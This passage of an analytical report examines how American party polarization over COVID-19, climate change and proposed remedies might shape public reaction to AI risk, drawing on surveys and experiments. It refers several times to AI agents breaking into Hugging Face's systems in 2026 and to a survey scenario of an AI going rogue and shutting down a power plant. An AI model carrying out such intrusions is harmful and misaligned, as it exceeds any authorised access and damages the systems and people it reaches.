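The politicians' names did not have a significantly larger effect in the United States than elsewhere. The effect was strongest in Sweden and Italy and close to zero in Britain. Flores and colleagues conclude that most democracies could polarize over a pandemic if politicians took opposing sides. If so, disagreement among leaders would explain why the American public was unusually divided and the Canadian public was not.

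Flores and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,463 of the American participants between October 30 and November 15, 2020, around the presidential election. This time the plans were about sharing vaccines with poorer countries, and the politicians were Trump and Joe Biden with their parties' policymakers. Democrats rated plans from their own side 1.13 and plans from the other side −0.15, while Republicans rated them 1.36 and −0.05. A politician's name changed support by about 1.3 points, around four times as much as in the seven-country experiment. Because the subject and the timing had both changed, it is impossible to know how much the election contributed.

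Expert endorsement has limits outside an experiment. *The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19* reports that only two months into the crisis, changing the source and framing of messages had no detectable effect on people, perhaps because they had already heard so much from politicians and the media. Experts may also be divided, and viewers may see a doctor on television as partisan despite the doctor's expertise. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* that critical care doctors' political ideology predicted their beliefs about COVID-19 treatments, as it did for the general public.

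### Other explanations for the split

Differences in local danger do not seem to explain why Democrats worried more than Republicans. The virus reached Democrats first, with early deaths concentrated in places such as New York, but Gadarian and colleagues found the same party gaps when they compared people within the same state and type of area and accounted for cases and deaths in their county. Tests were scarce in March 2020, so case counts were a poor measure of the virus's spread, which weakens this check. The later course of the pandemic is better evidence. If local danger had caused the gap, the gap should have closed as the virus spread through Republican counties, but *Partisan Pandemic* found that the effect of partisanship grew.

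Local danger did have some influence. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020) interviewed the same people before and during the pandemic, and found that the partisan gap in attitudes and behaviour was widest among those who most disliked the other party. This link was weaker in places with severe outbreaks, apparently because people there paid more attention to the virus and less to the parties.

Closures also burdened people unequally. Many office workers could work from home, while restaurant owners and factory workers could not, and rural people faced closures even with few cases nearby. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the opposition to lockdowns. It accounts for the May poll on reopening better than the March survey, in which Democrats were 9 points more likely to wash their hands more often, which costs almost nothing. Gadarian and colleagues controlled for income and education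 but not for occupation, so they could not fully separate the effect of party from that of working conditions. Canadian businesses also closed, but Canada had no comparable party divide that spring.

Changes in official advice gave people reasons to distrust health agencies. American officials told the public in February not to buy masks, then recommended face coverings in April. In June, more than 1,000 health professionals signed a letter supporting mass protests against racism. Many experts had condemned protests against lockdowns only weeks earlier, and conservatives saw a double standard. These episodes help explain why trust in experts fell among Republicans and why masks in particular became controversial. They cannot explain how the partisan gap began, because it was already visible in early March. Canadian health officials also reversed their advice on masks that April.

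The presidential election gave politicians a motive to disagree. Trump was running for a second term on the strength of the economy, which lockdowns were damaging, and Democrats were campaigning on his handling of the virus. This may explain why leaders diverged so quickly, and it fits the view that voters then followed them. The explanation is difficult to test because there is no American pandemic from a politically quiet year to compare. The partisan gap outlasted the election, however. Fan and colleagues still found it in February 2021, and the difference in vaccination came later.

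Gadarian and colleagues doubt that Republicans are simply less inclined to worry about disease, because Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, when Barack Obama was president. Republicans were also less likely to get vaccinated against swine flu under Obama. In both cases they may have distrusted the administration when it said that Ebola was under control and that the swine flu vaccine was worth having. The same distrust could make people more or less worried, depending on what the government said.

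Leaders' opposing messages are the explanation that best fits the evidence overall, because they account for the early start, the contrast with Canada and the change since Ebola. The case for this explanation is still circumstantial. Gadarian and colleagues say their data cannot identify how party identity came to affect health behaviour. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, found only nine eligible studies. Each collected data from a single period, so they cannot easily show which change came first.

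### How far an AI incident would resemble a pandemic

Like the virus in early 2020, advanced AI is a danger that most people cannot assess for themselves, and experts will probably have to revise some of their advice about it. Measures to reduce the danger would also impose costs on businesses and the regions that depend on them. Trump was president in both cases and used the word "hoax" in both, although in September 2026 he applied it directly to the danger. Congress may show early signs of a partisan split over AI, since its members' tweets about the virus diverged in February 2020, before most of the public had reacted.

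The pandemic may exaggerate how far an AI incident would divide people's behaviour. COVID-19 required almost everyone to change their habits for months, and shoppers could guess something about a person's politics if they weren't wearing a mask. Slowing AI development would mainly restrict a few companies. A Republican who thinks the risk is overblown and a Democrat who fears extinction could go on using the same chatbot without any visible difference between them, so any party gap would appear mostly in opinions and votes. But a mistaken belief about AI would do little harm to the person who held it, so people would have less reason to question their party's view. Many people did not question it even in the pandemic, when being wrong could kill them.

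An AI incident might also lack the local experience that weakened party loyalty in places with severe outbreaks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a company's systems, and almost nobody could see the damage firsthand. An AI-designed virus would affect people directly, and Americans would probably react to it much as they did to COVID-19, with the same disputes over masks and closures. They might then argue so much about the response that they paid little attention to AI's role in creating the virus.

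Americans had no opinion about COVID-19 at the beginning of 2020, whereas many in both parties were already worried about AI before the break-ins. The heads of AI companies also joined the 2026 warnings, while restaurant and airline owners rarely called for longer lockdowns during the pandemic.

China may also play the opposite role with AI. In March 2020, Republicans who blamed China for the virus could support closing the border as a precaution, whereas rivalry with China is an argument against pausing AI development.

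## Climate change and the environment: a party divide built over decades

Democrats and Republicans split over COVID-19 within two months of the first American case. They took about twenty years to split as clearly over climate change, which makes it easier to see whether politicians or voters split first.

### Two parties for the environment

In the early twentieth century, the debate over conservation was mainly within the Republican Party. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* recounts how progressives led by Theodore Roosevelt opposed an old guard allied with William Howard Taft. The modern environmental movement grew in the 1960s, after Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962), and held the first Earth Day in 1970. That year President Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Senate passed the Clean Air Act 73 to 0.

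Jeffrey Heninger's report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* examines how this agreement ended. Heninger works at AI Impacts, a research group that mostly studies the future of AI. His longest series of polls, described in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, comes from the General Social Survey. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say that the country spent too little on the environment. Support for more spending then rose sharply in both parties during the 1980s, especially among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade.

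The gap between the parties closed under Ronald Reagan, although he wanted a smaller government and his administration cut a new federal centre for climate research. Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against the cuts and won a partial reversal. But according to Jeffrey Heninger's *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, published by AI Impacts, the Reagan administration also backed the treaty to protect the ozone layer and did more than any other to design the United Nations panel that summarizes climate science. In 1992, under George H. W. Bush, the Senate approved the UN's framework treaty on climate change without a roll-call vote. Heninger concludes that a belief in small government doesn't by itself turn a party against environmental action.

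The country also had something like a climate shock in the summer of 1988. A drought lowered the Mississippi so much that barges struggled to use it, and fires burned through Yellowstone. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, said he was 99% certain that the greenhouse effect had arrived. Environmental groups, which had taken only an occasional interest in global warming, made it a main cause, but Democratic and Republican voters did not divide over it.

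Heninger traces the first partisan alliance to this decade, when climate scientists and environmentalists worked with Democrats in Congress. One of those Democrats, Senator Timothy Wirth, wanted to "ride the global warming issue" to promote energy conservation, which he thought was right even if the theory of warming was wrong. A Republican who heard this could reasonably suspect that the science was a pretext.

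### The split in Congress and among voters

In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate and won the endorsement of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had mostly stayed out of party politics. The next year his administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units. It covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon, and exempted solar and wind. Industries lobbied for exemptions until the plan collapsed. Republicans campaigned against the tax and gun control in the 1994 midterms and won the House for the first time in 40 years. The new majority held fewer climate hearings and invited sceptics and mainstream climate scientists in similar numbers.

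In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol was such a treaty, and Clinton signed it but never submitted it to the Senate. George W. Bush abandoned it after beating Gore in 2000. Some prominent Republicans still wanted to limit emissions, but their party moved away from that position. Senator John McCain co-sponsored a national bill, and Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced an emissions trading system as governor of California.

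Voting records broadly support Heninger's chronology. He finds that for decades Republicans in Congress were somewhat more likely than Democrats to oppose environmental laws, and that the gap grew abruptly in the early 1990s. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has scored members of Congress since 1970. By 2016 House Republicans voted the League's way 5% of the time and House Democrats 94%, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*. The following year Republican senators averaged 1%, their lowest score since the ratings began (Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*).

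The League of Conservation Voters' scores probably exaggerate the parties' disagreement about the environment, because the League chooses which votes to count. It overwhelmingly supports Democrats (Cama 2024, *Gap widens between Dems, GOP in new green scorecard*), and its *2025 Scorecard Report* discusses voting rights as well as energy.

Gallup's polls show when voters divided over global warming. The 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

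| Belief about global warming | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its effects have already begun | 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 |
| | 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 52% | 72% | 20 |
| | 2008 | 42% | 73% | 31 |
| | 2026 | 28% | 90% | 62 |

Republicans in Congress turned against environmental laws several years before Republican voters began to doubt that the climate was warming. This order fits the idea that voters learn what to think from their leaders.

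A complete explanation of the climate divide has to cover Democrats who became convinced as well as Republicans who became sceptical, but most explanations focus on the Republicans. Between 1997 and 2008, the share who thought warming had begun rose by 30 points among Democrats and fell by only 6 among Republicans. On the General Social Survey's question about environmental spending, however, Democratic support held steady through the 1990s and 2000s while Republican support fell steeply. Some of that fall may reflect a wider turn against government spending in the early 1990s.

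Republicans are still less united on climate change than the party gap suggests. In March 2026, 48% of Republicans under 30 thought the federal government was doing too little about it, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over (Kennedy and Pula, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, 2026). Among all Republicans, 54% supported taking part in international efforts. But *Americans Feel Climate Events, Split on Federal Action* (Change Research, 2026) found that only 10% of Republican voters rated federal climate action as extremely or very important that month, compared with 86% of Democratic voters.

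### Industry campaigns

In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks, some with industry funding, argued that the science was uncertain and that cutting emissions would damage the economy.

The timing casts doubt on the theory that these campaigns caused the split. Heninger notes in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that as late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism. Sceptical publications became common in 1996 and 1997, after Republicans in Congress had changed their votes. Heninger is unsure whether the think tanks influenced the politicians or the reverse.

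The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula doubt that the campaigns reached many voters. *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, their essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, reports that people and groups who denied climate change appeared in no more than 25% of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45% during the Kyoto debate to about 10% by 2014, yet the parties kept moving apart.

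However, Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaigns may have influenced Republican officeholders. If voters follow their leaders, a company can change public opinion by persuading a few hundred politicians, without appearing in the news.

### Kyoto, Gore and the Democratic message

The Kyoto debate is the only suspected cause of the divide with matching surveys from before and after it. Those surveys, by Krosnick and colleagues, found that strong partisans moved apart. But the debate was over by early 1998 and the gap kept widening for more than two decades, so Kyoto can explain only how the division among voters began.

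Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that after 2000, Republicans were mainly reacting against Democrats. They combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage. Climate scepticism among Republicans rose and fell with the amount of coverage that featured Democratic politicians, and the coverage tended to change first. At times, more than half of climate stories mentioned leading Democrats, whose messages almost always supported climate science or action. Republican politicians no longer appeared in most coverage, and under 20% of their messages during George W. Bush's presidency cast doubt on the science.

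Gore is the clearest example. Around the time his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him. In 2007 he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television stories on climate change and more than half of those on Fox News. National opinion on climate change did not shift after the film, but the parties moved further apart. Gore had led climate hearings since the early 1980s without dividing voters, which suggests that he became divisive only once he was a national party figure.

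To test the direction of cause and effect, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans. Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more sceptical. This is good evidence that such a backlash can happen, but it does not show how much of the real divide the backlash caused. Other things also changed when Democrats were most prominent in the news, including the 2008 recession, which gave people more pressing worries. Republicans could also hear their own side on talk radio or at campaign events, which the news analysis did not cover.

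Two other studies support the claim that politicians drove opinion, but not the claim that Democrats had more influence than Republicans. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' climate scepticism but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Many people learn what to think about evolution at church, so they need less guidance from politicians. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tracked public concern from 2002 to 2010 and found that politicians' signals and the state of the economy affected it most. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress, quotes their conclusion that "the elite partisan battle over the issue" constrains public opinion.

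### The choices of environmentalists

Heninger thinks environmentalists could have prevented the split by working with rising Republicans as well as with Gore, although he puts more blame on fossil fuel companies and think tanks. Many conservative think tanks had no public position on climate in the early 1990s, so environmentalists could still have approached them then.

*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Heninger offers little evidence about what the movement did in those years, apart from what Clinton and Gore did, and questions whether a Republican counterpart to Gore was available. It suggests that a split may have been inevitable once serious climate policies threatened the profits of an industry powerful enough to win a party's support.

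Heninger's best reply is the comparison with other countries. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, the gap between left and right in willingness to change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change was almost twice as wide in the United States as in any other country. Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had no significant gap. General hostility between parties does not explain the difference. South Koreans and the French are also bitterly divided over politics, and Heninger found no correlation across 14 countries between general party conflict and the climate divide.

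But that list also supports the reviewer. Six of the seven, all but Britain, produce very little oil or gas, so they had no large domestic industry with a reason to recruit a party against climate policy. Britain has also become a weaker example, because the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised in October 2025 to repeal the country's main climate law.

The best-supported explanation is that politicians divided the public by taking opposing positions. Industry probably contributed by influencing some of those politicians. It is plausible that environmentalists could have prevented the split, but this idea is largely untested.

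The split hurt the environmental movement. Heninger finds in AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* that support for environmentalism then stagnated or fell, Congress passed fewer major environmental laws, and presidents reversed one another's actions. In 2022 Democrats passed the country's largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, without any Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans repealed much of its support for clean energy.

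### Extreme weather and belief

The weather of the past two decades does not seem to have narrowed the party gap on climate change, which suggests that direct experience of a danger does not overcome party loyalty. Brulle and colleagues found that extreme weather had no effect on national concern about climate change between 2002 and 2010. Gallup, however, found that in 2012, 2016 and 2017, when 63% to 79% of Americans reported an unusually warm winter, the share who worried a great deal about global warming was at least five points higher than the year before. Other events could explain part of these increases, since the 2017 rise also followed Trump's first election victory.

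The weather may have affected the national total, but the parties moved further apart. The share of Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change averaged 15% between 2009 and 2016 and 11% since then, with a record low of 6% in 2026. Among Democrats, the average rose from 49% to 69%.

*Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) used votes rather than survey answers to compare California neighbourhoods before and after wildfires. Support for costly climate-related ballot measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within 5 kilometres of a recent fire and hardly at all beyond 15 kilometres. The increase came mostly from Democratic areas and was close to zero in strongly Republican ones. Nearby fires moved people who already thought climate change was real, which widened the local party gap.

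One reason may be that bad weather has always happened, so a sceptic can attribute any single fire or heat wave to chance. In Gallup's 2026 poll, people who had noticed a warmer winter attributed it to human-caused climate change by 68% to 26%, while those who had noticed a colder one attributed it to normal variation by 53% to 45%.

### Time, visible harm and industry in the case of AI

The politics of AI have changed faster than the politics of climate did. Since 2023, the balance of concern about AI in Pew's surveys has shifted more than twice as fast as the party gap on whether warming had begun grew in Gallup's polls before 2008, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Heninger wrote in 2024 that the AI safety movement felt like environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, when most people had yet to form a view. Two years later, Trump and Senator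 Bernie Sanders had publicly taken opposite sides, which is closer to the climate politics of the mid-1990s.

The parties also divide less over harms that are easier to see. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, the share of Republicans who worried a great deal ranged from 6% for global warming to 38% for drinking water pollution, according to a news agency report in the Miami Herald (2026). The risk of losing control of AI is remote and technical, like global warming. The data centers that run AI are easier to see, and 46% of Americans worried a great deal about their environmental impact, about as many as worried about global warming.

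A break-in by AI agents falls between the two. Few people see the damage, but investigators can trace the attack to a particular company's system, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. A sceptic would find it harder to blame chance for the attack than for a hot summer, but could still deny that it foreshadows a catastrophe.

The AI industry has weaker party ties than the oil industry did. Oil lies mostly in Republican-leaning states, while the largest cluster of data centers is in northern Virginia, which votes Democratic. Many AI developers also share their critics' worries. In AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Heninger compares AI safety researchers to people who try to make oil pipelines safer, because the researchers generally agree with AI companies that AI will be central to a good future. Most environmentalists never agreed with oil companies about fossil fuels.

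Those ties could still form quickly. When the Global Climate Coalition began work in 1989, fossil fuel companies' donations leaned only slightly Republican, and it was not obvious that their lobbying would favour one party. AI companies that expect to lose money from strict limits have a similar reason to look for allies, and the president has already taken their side against regulation.

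## Rejecting a risk because of the proposed remedy

An AI company that wants to avoid strict limits can argue that the limits cost too much or that the danger is exaggerated. Voters who dislike the limits can make the same two arguments, and some move from the first to the second without noticing. Psychologists call this solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy.

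A homeowner may doubt an inspector who says the roof is failing and needs a $20,000 replacement, but readily believe the same inspector if the repair costs $200. The price of the repair has no bearing on whether the roof is failing, though some doubt is reasonable because a roofer who wants the bigger job has a motive to exaggerate. Senator Wirth's remark about energy conservation gave Republicans a similar reason for suspicion.

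Solution aversion differs from objecting to the remedy itself. A Republican who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe might oppose a pause because China would keep developing AI anyway. That is a judgement about the remedy, and it doesn't change the 5% estimate. If the same person lowers the estimate to 1% on hearing that the remedy is a pause, that is solution aversion. If the estimate drops because Trump called the danger a hoax, and would have dropped whatever remedy was proposed, the cause is a party cue.

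In politics the three usually occur together. In one of his hoax posts, which RedState (2026) reproduced, Trump cited the cost of regulation in one sentence and dismissed the danger in the next.

### Campbell and Kay's experiments

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University named the effect in *Solution Aversion* (2014), which reported four studies, three of them experiments with between 120 and 188 participants each. Together, the studies on environmental questions linked Republicans' doubts about the science partly to a clash between their values and the most commonly discussed remedies.

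Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the climate experiment. Democrats and Republicans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy to address the warming. The policy was either government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market approach, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least as much as stated, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market policy. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy.

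The other 78% of those Republicans did not necessarily deny global warming, because someone who expected a rise of 2 degrees would also have been counted among them. The sample was also small. If the experiment divided 160 people evenly between the two parties and the two remedies, each group had about 40 people, and the margin of error on the 33-point difference was about 20 points. The proposed remedy probably did affect people's answers, but the effect could be less than half as large as the one measured.

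Democrats may not have reacted because the experiment did not include a remedy they disliked. Campbell told VICE News that the market remedy still addressed a problem Democrats cared about and was not one they would normally oppose. To test whether liberals show solution aversion, the researchers turned to gun policy. Participants read about violent home break-ins along with a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happened when the remedy was looser laws. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) likewise reports that liberals were much more concerned about intruders when they heard that gun control would reduce the violence.

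A third experiment, on air pollution that damages the lungs, also fits the pattern, according to Duke Today. The researchers said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

### Later evidence on climate

Later climate studies support parts of the idea, but they measured slightly different things. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024 for *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, registering their predictions in advance. Republicans were more favourable to adapting to climate change, for instance through stricter building codes, than to cutting emissions. They were more favourable still when the questions presented adaptation as a response to extreme weather without mentioning climate change. Both differences held for beliefs and policy support but not for what people planned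 to do themselves.

This shows that Republicans' resistance depends on the remedy, as solution aversion predicts. It is weaker evidence that the remedy changes their beliefs, because the questions about beliefs also differed. For adaptation, people said whether harm from extreme weather was getting worse, while for emissions they said whether climate change was real and human-caused. A Republican can accept the first claim and reject the second regardless of the proposed remedy.

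An experiment by Zhou (2016) is more discouraging. In March 2014, he divided 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents into nine groups. Eight read different persuasive messages about climate change, and the ninth read only a sentence on the subject. Reading a persuasive message made people more resistant to climate action, whatever it said and whoever it came from. Each group had about 53 people, so comparisons between messages are rough. The experiment suggests that a well-chosen message cannot easily undo years of party conflict. It was not a failed replication of Campbell and Kay, because Zhou asked about support for action rather than belief in the danger.

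Ordinary polls cannot show whether people's views of a proposed remedy affect their belief in the risk. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a carbon tax or an emissions trading scheme, more so among Republicans than among Democrats. They point out that belief may influence support, but people may also doubt the science because they oppose the policy.

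### Geoengineering and the same scientific article

*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, tested how a proposed remedy affects people's judgement of evidence. It later appeared in a journal as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). In the study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England each read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In another, scientists called for investment in geoengineering, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The third, a control, was about traffic lights. All participants then rated the soundness of the same article, adapted from real research, which warned that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought.

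People with hierarchical and individualist values, who tend to doubt climate science, rated the article as sounder after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits. People with egalitarian and communal values rated it as less sound. The shifts were small and about equal in size, so roughly half of the narrowing of the gap between the groups came from people inclined to believe the science trusting it less. Anyone who hopes to unite the public behind a warning about AI should want to know whether a narrower gap comes from doubters trusting the warning more or from believers trusting it less.

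The gap was also no smaller after the geoengineering story than after the one about traffic lights. In the American sample, the story about emission limits had widened it. The gap in the perceived danger of climate change did not differ significantly between the three groups. A remedy can therefore affect how people judge new evidence without changing how dangerous they think the problem is, at least on an issue where they have already taken sides.

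Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* argues that the news story misled its readers. The story said geoengineering would spare consumers and businesses the heavy cost of regulation, but the US National Academy of Sciences put the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air at $400–1,000 per tonne. Safe use would also require carbon prices and international agreements, which many conservatives dislike. In a real debate, an opponent would have pointed out these problems. The objection also applies to AI, because a remedy that sounds like free enterprise may lose its appeal once someone explains who will enforce it.

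### Which party each AI remedy strains

No single remedy for AI risk is as closely tied to one party as a carbon tax is. The table lists the commitments that each remedy is likely to strain, judged from the parties' usual positions rather than from survey results. Most of the percentages, and the off-switch figures mentioned earlier, come from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

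| Remedy | Commitments it is likely to strain | Closest survey question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or ban | Republican: economic growth and the lead over China | Ban a local data center rather than allow it with no AI rules | 63% | 49% |
| Licensing | Republican: freedom to do business without permission | Formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Mandatory testing | Republican if a regulator runs it, Democratic if security agencies do | Safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
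| | | National-security testing | 56% | 65% |
| Liability | Republican: protecting businesses from lawsuits | Hold companies liable for harm to children (Toscano and Stone) | Strong support | Strong support |
| Export controls | Democratic: international openness; Republican: free trade | Controls on AI exports to adversaries | 61% | 72% |
| Treaties | Republican: national sovereignty | Coordinate with other countries | 55% | 49% |

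The institute favours regulation, and the wording of its questions probably increased support for it. Voters could choose mandatory standards that would stop AI from escaping human control or being used to make biological weapons, or no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal acts. They chose standards by 78% to 8%.

The partisan gaps only loosely match the strains. Republicans were more supportive of remedies involving security and rivalry with other countries, and Democrats of government-led standards and international coordination. But Republicans were as willing as Democrats to require a formal review before release, which closely resembles the kind of permission their party usually resists. This may be because the question mentioned no politician or price. A remedy described in a single phrase may not bother people enough to trigger solution aversion.

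Most of these gaps are also within the margin of error. The survey included about 339 Republicans. If it included a similar number of Democrats, the margin of error on a gap between the parties is about 10 points after adjusting for the institute's weighting. The institute calls partisan differences negligible and describes the 11-point gap on export controls as the widest in the study, but its own figures for a data center without AI rules differ by 14 points.

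Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. When the choice was between banning a local data center and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% the data center. When the data center came with safety requirements, transparency rules and worker retraining, 38% chose the ban and 47% the data center. About a third of the ban's supporters were apparently objecting to the lack of rules. The survey found the same pattern for advanced AI. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban, by 66% to 21%.

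The institute also says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails. But only 47% of all voters preferred a regulated data center to a ban, so those figures probably come from a different question, which asked voters to choose between a regulated data center and an unregulated one.

### Trump voters and federal preemption

Republicans have commitments that favour some AI laws, including a commitment to the authority of the states. The Institute for Family Studies tested this with an experiment in its voter survey. Toscano and Stone told each respondent about one hypothetical congressional candidate, randomly choosing the candidate's party and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws (known as preemption), or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents then said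 whether the description made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who supported liability. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they turned against Republican candidates who wanted to preempt state laws, but they favoured such candidates in Democratic states. Republicans had mixed views on faster permits, and any loss of support for candidates who backed them was small.

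These results may reflect which party controls a state as much as principle. Conservatives in Tennessee can expect a Republican legislature to write their state's AI laws, but conservatives in California cannot. A federal law that overrides state laws could therefore worry Republicans in the party's strongest states and reassure those elsewhere.

Support for liability was highest for the most serious harms. About 70% of voters wanted major fines for a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% for one whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, compared with 43% for one whose AI gave wrong help with schoolwork. Support in the five Republican-leaning states that the institute studied most closely tended to be above the national average.

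The institute had publicly opposed preemption before the survey, and Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of how a single issue will affect their vote. Random assignment makes the comparisons between positions more trustworthy than the size of any effect. But the experiment measured reactions to candidates, not whether a remedy changed how dangerous people thought AI was.

### Did Republicans doubt the danger or the remedy?

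Before September 2026, Republicans showed little sign of rejecting AI risk because they disliked the proposed remedy. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 52% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The parties were closer on mandatory standards (77% and 82% in favor) and nearly identical on whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can control it (83% and 84%). Republicans were somewhat less worried than Democrats but nearly as willing to accept rules, and solution aversion depends on disliking the rules.

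The survey's question about losing control of AI is less useful here. It asked together whether the risk was serious and whether Congress should address it, so a person who believed in the danger but distrusted Congress had no good answer.

Many Republicans among the state legislators surveyed in 2021 and 2022 opposed formal regulation but still took AI's risks seriously, which is closer to an honest objection to the remedy.

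By late September, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious. The remedies under discussion had become more drastic and Trump had dismissed the danger, so solution aversion and party cues both predict growing doubt among Republicans.

The timing slightly favours party cues as the explanation. Sanders and Amodei had made their proposals public before Politico's pollster began interviewing, but the widest gaps appeared only in polls taken after Trump's posts. This is weak evidence, because Amodei's essay was only a day old when the interviews began and the later polls asked different questions.

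### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could settle more of this by giving all participants the same account of the Hugging Face attack and the same independent estimate of the danger. They would randomly assign participants to read about no remedy, a government-ordered pause, or a remedy that conservatives tend to like, such as export controls combined with private testing. Half of each group would also read that a leader of their own party had dismissed the danger. Someone unconnected with the estimate should propose the remedy, so that participants have less reason to suspect the motives of the scientist who made the estimate. Participants would then say how likely an AI catastrophe is before saying whether they support the remedy.

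- If solution aversion is at work, Republicans who read about the pause should give a lower estimate of the danger than those who read about no remedy, even when no politician appears.
- If party cues are at work, the estimate should fall when the leader dismisses the danger, whichever remedy people read about.
- If people are objecting to costs, the pause should get little support but leave the estimate unchanged.

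About 30 Republicans in each group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Campbell and Kay found. Large effects in small studies often shrink when replicated, so planning for a difference of 10 points would be safer. That takes about 390 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 2,350 Republicans and as many Democrats. Testing whether the leader's words make solution aversion stronger would take considerably more people.

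A study should also have Democrats read about a remedy they are likely to resent, such as putting AI companies under military control. If their estimate of the danger then fell, which party doubts AI risk would depend partly on which remedy the public hears about first.

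## Who is blamed and which party is trusted

After a disaster, the remedy people want depends partly on whom they blame. Someone who blames OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face may want stricter liability for AI companies, while someone who blames President Trump may want to vote his party out. People assign blame by judging who caused the harm, whose job it was to prevent it and whether anyone could have seen it coming. Few voters know enough to judge all this, and several officials usually share responsibility, so party loyalty can influence which officials they blame.

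### Blame after Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, each party could blame the other's officials, because President George W. Bush was a Republican while Louisiana's governor and the city's mayor were Democrats. That November, Louisiana State University researchers asked Louisianans to rate each level of government. Republicans gave the federal government 6.0 on average, the state 4.3 and local government 3.8, according to The Washington Times (2005). Democrats rated all three about the same, at 4.7, 5.0 and 5.0. One reason may be that many of the state's Democrats lived around New Orleans, where people rated every level of government more harshly.

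Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo (2008) tested whether people were reacting to officials' parties or to their responsibilities. In May 2006, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 397 adults online, according to *Assigning Blame*, a page from START, an American research consortium on terrorism. Participants ranked seven officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Some saw only the officials' names, while others also saw each official's party, job title or both.

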